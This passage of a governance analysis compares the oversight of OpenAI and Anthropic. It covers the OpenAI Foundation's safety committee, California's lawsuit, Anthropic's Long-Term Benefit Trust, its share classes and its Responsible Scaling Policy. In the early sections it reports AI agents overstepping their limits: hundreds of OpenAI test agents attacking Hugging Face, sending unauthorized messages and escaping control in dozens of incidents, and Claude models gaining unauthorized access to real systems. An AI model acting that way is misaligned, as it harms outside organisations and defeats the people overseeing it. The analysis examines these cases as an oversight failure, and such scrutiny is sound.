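| A weekend in July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports that many training and testing jobs remain paused until they meet a stricter security standard. |
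| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its largest training run. |

The choices of June 27 and July 7 were both safety decisions, because OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble and chose to continue. OpenAI's earlier choice not to run its monitors on these tests also mattered, because those monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

It is not publicly known whether, before the attack, anyone told the SSC about the agents' unauthorized messages, the advice of June 27 or the server crash. The committee could hardly have known about the attack itself, since OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind it. Most likely, none of the earlier warning signs reached the committee either, because staff who did not think them serious enough to stop a test probably would not have reported them to a group of part-time directors. If staff did report them, the SSC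 was itself at fault for letting the tests go on.

Either way, a review just before release would have come too late, because the models caused the harm while OpenAI was still testing them, with no product launch involved. As models become able to do damage during training and testing, a power that an outside body uses only at launch protects people less. The SSC's mandate does cover development, but the committee would need weekly reports from inside the laboratory to use it at that stage.

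After the incident, OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the investigation. It is not known who ordered the pauses in training that followed. It could have been the SSC, Altman or the company's security staff. Even if the committee gave the order, it would be hard to show that this was decisive, because management by then had ample reason of its own to pause, with the public alarmed and a victim that had gone to the police. Сизов reports that by September 10, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

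Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests, so the Foundation's oversight cannot fully explain the problem. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's case was the most serious, partly because so many agents coordinated and because staff had noticed the problem early but failed to fix it properly. The early discovery is more damaging to the Foundation because it means there was something to report.

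### California goes to court

Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. A year earlier, Bonta had accepted an arrangement in which the Foundation would keep the company safe.

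The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

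Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also use against a company with no nonprofit parent. He can seek $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. He can also ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, without having to prove what the SSC knew or why it did nothing.

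The suit also suggests that the meetings set out in the memorandum have not given Bonta the information he needs. OpenAI had agreed to give his office "timely information about its operations", but he had to use subpoenas. His complaint describes the response as a smattering of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, Bonta, who enforces the Foundation's promises, has had trouble learning about the incidents that would show whether it kept them.

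### How independent is the committee?

The Foundation formally has broad power to dismiss the company's directors, but nine of its own 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Removing company directors for recklessness would take at least six votes, so at least four would have to come from people voting against themselves or their colleagues on that board. Transformer reported in 2025 that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, who is one of the nine.

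OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way "to avoid fragmented governance". This has some merit, because people who attend the company's board meetings should know more about it than the directors of 2023 did. But shared membership works less well as a check, because directors who had approved a plan for the company would have to review their own decision on behalf of the mission.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties do not prove that anyone put profit first, but the company's board decides for itself which of its directors count as independent.

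OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's judgments. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied whether models could threaten the people who build them.

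In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also listed slowing development as something companies could do. Given these views, he seems unlikely to approve decisions without questioning them.

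The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, suggests that the appointment looked more like public relations than good governance, since it came amid an uproar over safety. The timing was convenient, and Christiano joined just after Astra's release, too late to vote on it. But his motives matter more than OpenAI's, because as a committee member he can ask for test results, object and resign in public, whatever the reason for inviting him.

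Christiano is still only one member of the SSC, however, and every other member except Kolter also sits on the company's board. He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI "by externally verifiable behavior and results", but so far the SSC offers very little that outsiders can verify.

### Who does the committee's work?

Part-time directors cannot inspect thousands of test results alone. According to Not For Private Gain, there was no public evidence by September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff to help the SSC oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March, who mostly worked on grants, and it had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company it is supposed to supervise as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research,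 so he may have meant this more narrowly than it sounds.

The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. OpenAI could argue that the SSC therefore does not need its own staff. But the apparent shortage is harder to excuse when the Foundation has the right to demand a team of engineers for the SSC. If the SSC has none, the Foundation's directors have probably not asked.

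Borrowed staff could help, but their careers would depend on the managers whose work they were checking. An independent team of ten could read the logs of a long test and tell Kolter about a problem that management had missed or played down. Without such a team, the committee mostly sees what management chooses to send.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. If the SSC sees their findings in full, it will have a source of information that does not depend on management. But the assessors cannot stop a release, and OpenAI set up the program itself.

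### A rulebook that fell behind

A related weakness is that by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework for 17 months, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework did not mention the new corporate structure or the SSC's power to halt a release. On August 18, OpenAI said that it would update the framework in response to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities. That was sensible, but such rules are meant to set the standard before a model is waiting for release.

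In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The new framework applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases and omits the commitment to stop development at the critical level, whereas the Preparedness Framework includes that commitment and also covers models used only inside the company. But only the new framework has legal force, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its published framework.

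This gives the SSC a larger role than it might seem. If OpenAI departs from the stricter framework, the state may have no violation to punish, and the committee is one of the few bodies that could hold OpenAI to it. The treatment of Astra suggests that the committee did not insist on the exact terms, unless it granted an exception in private.

### The missing report and the stock listing

OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. None is publicly known as of early December 2026, more than a year after the restructuring. The memorandum does not give a date for the first report, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the year. A useful report would name the models that the SSC delayed, or at least give the length of each delay and the kind of risk involved, but the memorandum does not require that much detail.

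OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) reports that the filing was confidential. OpenAI's finance chief has told employees to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would not by itself take away the Foundation's powers. New investors would buy ordinary shares, and the Foundation would still appoint the board through its Class N shares. A listing would not automatically cancel the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, though Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the right will survive.

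Shareholders could remove directors somewhat more easily as the Foundation's stake shrank. If every share votes and the Foundation uses its original 26% to back a director, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for removal to reach two-thirds of the total. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have cut the stake to 22.3%, which would lower the figure to about 86%. At 15%, it would be about 78%, which is still a large majority. The Foundation would also fill any seats that shareholders emptied.

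Incentives are a bigger concern. The Foundation has a warrant that gives it extra shares only if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Based on the October 2025 valuation and ignoring new shares, OpenAI would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC toward speed. One delayed model would barely affect the odds of a payout over 15 years, but if OpenAI went public, the nine directors on both boards would see from the share price within hours what investors thought of a delay.

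A listing could also make the committee's work more visible. A public company has to tell investors about many events that could affect its share price, and a long halt to an important model might be one of them. Outsiders might then rely less on Kolter, who is now almost the only source for what the SSC has done.

The Foundation's control is most vulnerable to its own directors, because the memorandum lets them decide whether to give up the Class N shares. Investors could again make funding conditional on changes to OpenAI's structure, before or after a listing. The nine directors who also sit on the company's board would have enough votes to accept those conditions. Bonta would probably get 21 days' notice, since giving up the shares would change who controls the company. He would then have to decide whether to go to court.

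## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do, and who can overrule it?

The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is to elect four of the company's seven directors, who oversee the company as any board would. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the Trust has no safety committee that can halt a release, so it can affect safety decisions only if it keeps control of those seats when somebody powerful objects. Outsiders could hardly judge whether it would until October 2026, when Anthropic filed to list its shares and published the previously secret agreement that governs the Trust. But the same filing gave Anthropic's seven founders a special share that strengthened their position in any dispute with the Trust.

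### A trust with no beneficiaries

Anthropic set up the Trust under Delaware common law as a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than particular people. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic gave the Trust the company's own purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly carries out the balancing that the law requires of any public benefit corporation.

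This duty does not require the trustees to put safety first. They could justify replacing directors who wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous. They could also justify backing the release if they thought a delay would give the market to a less careful rival. Anthropic argued in 2023 that its safety research depends on building frontier models, which commercial success helps pay for.

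Anthropic wanted its directors to answer to someone besides investors, so it created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one that votes for directors and has no interest in profit.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. One was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic has said that the trustees also consult the company about new members. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit.

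Only four of the five places were filled at the time of the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one left from 2023
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
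- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic (Anthropic, 2026), and the Trust's own share has no claim on profits. Neither the trustees nor the Trust would lose money if delaying a model lowered the share price. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, would gain from a higher share price.

But people without a financial stake can still be too deferential. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He pointed out that the founders had helped select the first ones, which could either preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

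### From one seat to four

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for a 2021 funding round. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and Anthropic's lawyers used the time to look for weaknesses in the design. In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, for the Trust. These shares would let the Trust elect more directors as time passed and as the company raised money, and a majority of the board within four years.

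Anthropic said it chose this slow start because it wanted to be able to correct an untested structure and thought that young companies often work best with few people to consult. The timetable depended partly on fundraising, so the Trust's rights grew quickly. A commenter on the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* calculated that the Trust probably had a right to three of the five board seats once Anthropic had raised more than $6 billion. The board later grew to seven, and since February 2026 the Trust has had the right to elect four members, according to Zinner.

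The Trust's right to elect a director has no effect until the Trust uses it. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was vacant because a director had resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie on the board, so he would have decided if the Trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it.

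### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's stock offering closed on November 20, 2026, at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The company now has five classes of shares, listed on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary stockholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A shares |
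| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust (one share) | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers most stockholder decisions, including electing the three directors the Trust does not choose. Investors used to elect one of these directors separately. Now the founders can fill all three seats if they agree among themselves, and Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they will generally not be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

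The founders' Class F share of the vote doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues new stock, and it doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and keep their say over the Class F vote. They might then control the general vote with little money at stake, which would make it easier for them to accept a costly delay. For now, each still owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Those shares also carry votes, so the founders' total share of the general vote is above 50.1%.

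Class F votes as a block only when a majority of the seven founders agree. If four of them back a candidate for director, all Class F votes go to that person. Otherwise, Class F votes split in the same proportion as Class A votes, for example 60 to 40, so the other stockholders effectively decide.

Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but both hold Class N shares, which carry no general votes. Their contracts to supply computing power and financing give them other kinds of leverage.

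### How the Trust can reach a release

In its prospectus, Anthropic says that the Trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees therefore cannot order a test, stop a training run, refuse a release or rewrite the company's safety rules. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive. They can influence a release only through the directors they choose, the advice they give, and advance notice of certain actions.

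The directors are by far the most important of these routes. When Anthropic filed for its listing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two directors the Trust had elected, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. These two are in a good position to ask for test results before a launch. The Trust's four directors together could outvote the other three to delay a launch, but the trustees cannot tell them how to vote.

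It is also unclear whether a model launch would go to the directors for review. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on launches. Without one, management could release a model on its own authority unless the directors had arranged to review it.

The trustees also advise the board and management on how to reduce the risks of AI. Their advice might matter a good deal, since executives may listen to a former chair of the Federal Reserve on how institutions fail. But they can ignore the advice, and outsiders will rarely learn that it was given.

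The third route is notice. In 2023 Anthropic said that it had to notify the Trust of actions that "could significantly alter the corporation or its business". Under the charter in force in early October 2026, these included:

- the transfer of a sufficiently capable model
- the transfer of a majority of Anthropic's shares

If Anthropic agreed to give another company a copy of its strongest model, the trustees would hear about it in advance and could raise their concerns with the four directors they elected. Those directors could call a meeting and vote the deal down four to three. If the directors refused, the trustees could start replacing them, but the transfer might go through first.

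Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. That overstates the trustees' power if they have only a right to notice, because they could then block a decision only by persuading or replacing directors. The notice rule probably does not cover an ordinary product launch either. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive a copy of it, so Anthropic would not be transferring the model in the usual sense.

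The Trust is only indirectly what Anthropic calls "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". In Anthropic's own example from 2023, the Trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else. The Trust's power is over who runs the company and what they expect to answer for, and it has to work long before a particular model is ready.

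### The Trust tries to replace a director

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in one of their four directors because he has supported several launches without reading the test results. Normally they would vote to remove him, and the Trust would use its single Class T share to do it. The founders' 50.1% would not count, because it applies only to the other three seats.

But Anthropic says on the cover of the prospectus that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, and there is at least one qualification. Zinner reports that one of the four seats requires an additional approval. Four votes make a majority on the seven-member board. The Trust can fill three seats by itself and the founders can fill three, so the seat that needs the extra approval could decide any vote on which the two groups disagree.

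Suppose the director sits in that seat, and the trustees propose a replacement who has spent years testing dangerous models. The board's nominating committee rejects her, and the matter goes to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

The founders have influence on the committee that deals with the Trust's candidates because one of them, Daniela Amodei, is a member. She is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but she can serve because the Trust controls a majority of Anthropic's board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" exempt from that requirement.

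The employees would vote with their Class E shares. Founders receive none of these shares, and employees who join a competitor lose theirs, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If the employees backed the Trust, it would gain a fourth director of its own choosing. If they backed the committee, the trustees would have to find another candidate or accept the director they wanted to remove.

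The employees' vote is hard to predict. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees work for its founders, and most have probably never met a trustee. But many joined because they worry about dangerous AI. They would also risk less than OpenAI's staff did, because choosing one director over another would not threaten the company's survival. If the trustees could explain publicly what the old director had missed, they might well win the vote.

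An employee vote would at least make it hard to defeat the Trust quietly. The founders would have to give the staff a reason for rejecting a candidate with expertise in testing models, and the dispute would almost certainly reach the press.

The main problem is time, because a committee decision and a company-wide vote could easily take several weeks, and the old director would probably keep his seat in the meantime. If the launch that worried the trustees was ten days away, they would do better to ask all four of their directors for a delay than to try to replace one.

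### Stockholders try to abolish the Trust

Stein-Perlman (2024) made the best-known criticism of the Trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, arguing that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" it under terms the company had not published. He added that even people who sincerely wanted a strong Trust could have written an agreement that left it powerless in practice, because the Trust would have to act against others with enormous sums at stake.

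The criticism drew on what Anthropic and its advisers had said. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) gives three ways to amend the original arrangements. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors, though the second option lasted only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees would in effect have been negotiating with people they had chosen. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent.

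Anthropic defended this last option as a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, arguing that somebody had to be able to stop the trustees if they became erratic or used their power for a private cause. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust became more powerful. These arguments are reasonable, but without the thresholds, nobody outside the company could tell whether the failsafe was limited to emergencies or could be used in any serious disagreement with investors.

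In early October 2026, loops found no provision in Anthropic's charter that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any way to dismantle the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

On October 22 the Wall Street Journal still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement and an agreement among its founders as exhibits to the prospectus, according to Rijo. In the same filing, Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including chip prices and revenue targets. The filing answers the complaint about secrecy, although it came more than three years after Anthropic announced the Trust. Investors, employees and critics can now check the rules before a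 dispute begins.

The new voting structure also changes who could use a failsafe. Suppose the Trust's directors hold back a major model for six months, and several large investment funds want to abolish the Trust. The funds might first try to amend the charter. Under Delaware law, the board has to propose such an amendment, and the Trust elects most of the board. As the only holder of Class T shares, the Trust would also get a separate vote on any amendment that would harm that class's special rights.

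The funds might then try to use the stockholder failsafe. If it still worked as it did in 2023 and used the general vote, they could not succeed without the founders. Even if every other Class A holder joined them, they would have at most 49.9% of that vote, and a supermajority means more than half. Amazon and Google could not help, because their shares carry no general votes.

The founders would be in a much stronger position because they would start with 50.1% of the vote. To reach a 75% threshold, they would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the Class A votes. To reach 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes. They already own some Class A shares. The rule, which Anthropic presented in 2023 as protection for stockholders, would therefore mainly protect the founders.

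The actual rules involve more people than this simple calculation. Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as very difficult because it needs substantial agreement from several parties. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to somebody who does not share its mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This is a much weaker safeguard than the Trust because directors can meet that duty so easily.

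### Founders against trustees

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as meaning that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through Class F, and can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. He also thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The present trustees' backgrounds partly support this view. Anthropic's prospectus describes them as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four is mainly known for work on it, unlike Christiano, a former trustee.

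Anthropic presents the Trust as an independent body that holds the company to its mission. It also told investors that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", so it evidently sees no conflict in giving power to both the Trust and the founders. Frazier is more cautious than Anthropic but less pessimistic than Mowshowitz. He called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but thinks a lot depends on who the trustees are.

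These views conflict less than they seem to, because the Trust could face two different opponents. One is a group of investors who want faster releases. Anthropic's account is convincing in this case, because the investors can't elect most of the board or win a general vote against united founders. The founders would have good reason to side with the Trust if they also wanted to be careful.

The other possible opponent is the founders, who might decide that a rival is about to overtake them and that a risky launch is worth it. In that dispute Mowshowitz's reading is more persuasive, since the founders run the company, hold three board seats and would probably start with the employees' sympathy. This case is also more important for safety decisions, because the founders would be the ones making the risky choice.

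The founders' advantage is limited because they must persuade the employees and can use Class F as a block only if most founders agree. If Dario and Daniela Amodei wanted to release a model and the other five founders objected, the siblings could not use that block against the Trust. The Trust is therefore weakest when the founders and staff are united, and much stronger when a proposed release divides them.

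### Most of the founders leave

According to Lichtenberg, Class F ends once the number of founders in the company that holds it, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

If founders leave until only three remain, the share still carries its full 50.1%, and any two of the three are a majority. Those two could decide every general vote and fill three board seats, even if they had given away nearly all their stock. If one of the three then left, the share would disappear after the 90 days.

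Class A holders would then elect the three directors by ordinary vote. The board would also split into three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term. Companies have long used staggered boards like this to slow hostile takeovers. A buyer who acquired every Class A share might have to wait through several annual elections to fill the three seats, and would still face four directors elected by the Trust.

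Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic at that point. It would certainly have more influence on the board than anyone else, with no bloc of founders to counter it. But the longer terms could also slow the trustees. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors from a staggered board only for cause, so the Trust would need to keep its right of removal after the change. Otherwise it might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who ignored a dangerous test result.

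The end of Class F would also give outside stockholders control of the general vote for the first time since the listing. Their numbers could grow, because Anthropic's Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If a stockholder supermajority could still change the Trust then, a few large funds could start to gather one without asking any founder.

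Until they succeeded, most of Anthropic's board would answer to at most five trustees. The trustees choose their own successors and can serve as long as their colleagues keep renewing their terms.

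## Has the Long-Term Benefit Trust changed what Anthropic does?

The Trust has visibly used only its power to elect directors. Since 2024 it has put four people on Anthropic's board.

| Director | Joined | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data software company |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a White House official in Donald Trump's first term |
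| Vas Narasimhan | Spring 2026 | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority on the board. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the Trust had still not replaced him on October 7, according to loops. That left the Trust's directors with only half of the filled seats for more than four months. During that time, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and it prepared to sell shares to the public. Finding a director for a company of this size is hard because so many qualified people have business with it. But electing directors is the Trust's main job, and this was a bad time to have an empty seat.

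None of the four directors is a specialist in AI safety. Narasimhan probably has the most relevant experience, because he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. A drug company has to convince a regulator that a product is safe before selling it, so he is used to launches waiting for test results.

### From safety research to central banking

The trustees have changed even more than the board. The five founding trustees in 2023 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who still chairs the Trust; the safety researcher Paul Christiano; Jason Matheny, who runs the think tank RAND; Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity Evidence Action; and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed AI safety first among their fields.

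Matheny and Christiano left within a year, Christiano for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined in 2025. Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trustees' experience as spanning global health, national security, law, policy and economics, and no longer listed AI safety.

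One view is that the Trust has lost the judgment it most needs. If the trustees received a report concluding that a new model was not hiding dangerous abilities from its testers, Bernanke would have to ask someone else whether the experiments supported that conclusion. Christiano could have judged this himself. Anthropic chose Bernanke largely for other reasons. Daniela Amodei, its president, said he would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies.

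The other view is that running a company valued at $965 billion in May 2026 requires different skills. Shah argued in January that AI was becoming a defining factor in competition between countries, and that the Trust needed people who understood this. The trustees may also have to resist the founders or large investors, and a man who ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis has worked under more pressure than most researchers. OpenAI's board in 2023 included a leading AI scientist and an AI policy expert, and it lost its fight with Sam Altman in five days, partly because its members were inexperienced.

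The change is also less complete than the job titles suggest. Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense technology. He has spent his career deciding how much difficult measurements prove, which is a large part of judging a model's safety tests.

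The new trustees are probably better equipped than the old ones for an open fight over control, but worse equipped to find flaws in technical reports. That weakness matters more than it used to, because Anthropic has since given the Trust more reports to read. The trustees could fix much of it by filling their fifth seat, which was vacant when Anthropic listed its shares, with someone who has tested models professionally.

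Cuéllar vacated that seat in August 2026, seven months after joining the Trust, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees own no shares, but a trustee who might want a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's work as a trustee. Still, requiring former trustees to wait a year or two before joining Anthropic would protect their independence more than another assurance that they hold no equity.

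### A Claude model held back in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It did not release Claude until March 2023, partly because it feared setting off a race.

The Trust had no part in this, because it did not exist yet. The decision belonged to a company run by its founders.

This makes it harder to credit the Trust with any cautious decision Anthropic made later, since the founders had already given up a commercial lead without a trust to push them. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times outside events force it to act.

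### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's main safety rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board approved the original policy and must approve any change after consulting the Trust, so the trustees are consulted on changes but don't vote on them.

The early versions tied safeguards to what a model could do. For example, if a model could seriously help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching protections in place before going further. The 2023 post acknowledged that this could mean temporarily pausing the training of more powerful models.

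Later versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy loosened some requirements. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six, arguing that testing more often had led to worse tests. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. But it kept the central commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

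Under Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic no longer held itself to that commitment regardless of what its rivals did. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

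Two promises to delay remain, both of which depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all the competitors with such models can make that case for their own, Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions.

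Neither promise is likely to apply often. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. The second promise stops applying if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the policy doesn't require it to.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the old policy could not be changed, but it is less convincing on whether the change mattered. A company that breaks a clear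 public promise has to explain itself, and Anthropic now has fewer such promises.

The timing was also awkward. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research automation threshold that would trigger stronger requirements, but added that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the rules that depended on that threshold.

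The Trust had a right to be consulted on the biggest change ever made to Anthropic's safety rules. It had also already put at least two directors on the board that approved the rewrite. Bahl and Robinson had left, so the only trustees to consult were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. The policy's changelog doesn't mention their advice. They may have supported the rewrite, asked for changes and got them, or objected and let it pass. If they objected strongly, the obvious next step was to replace directors, which they did not do.

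### The report that needs the Trust's approval

The February rewrite also gave the Trust a conditional vote, a power that its share in the company does not provide. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the company's models can do, how the company protects against misuse, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a report is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead, then send their decision to the board and the Trust. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also explains. Marginal risk is Anthropic's term for the risk its models add to what other companies' models already cause.

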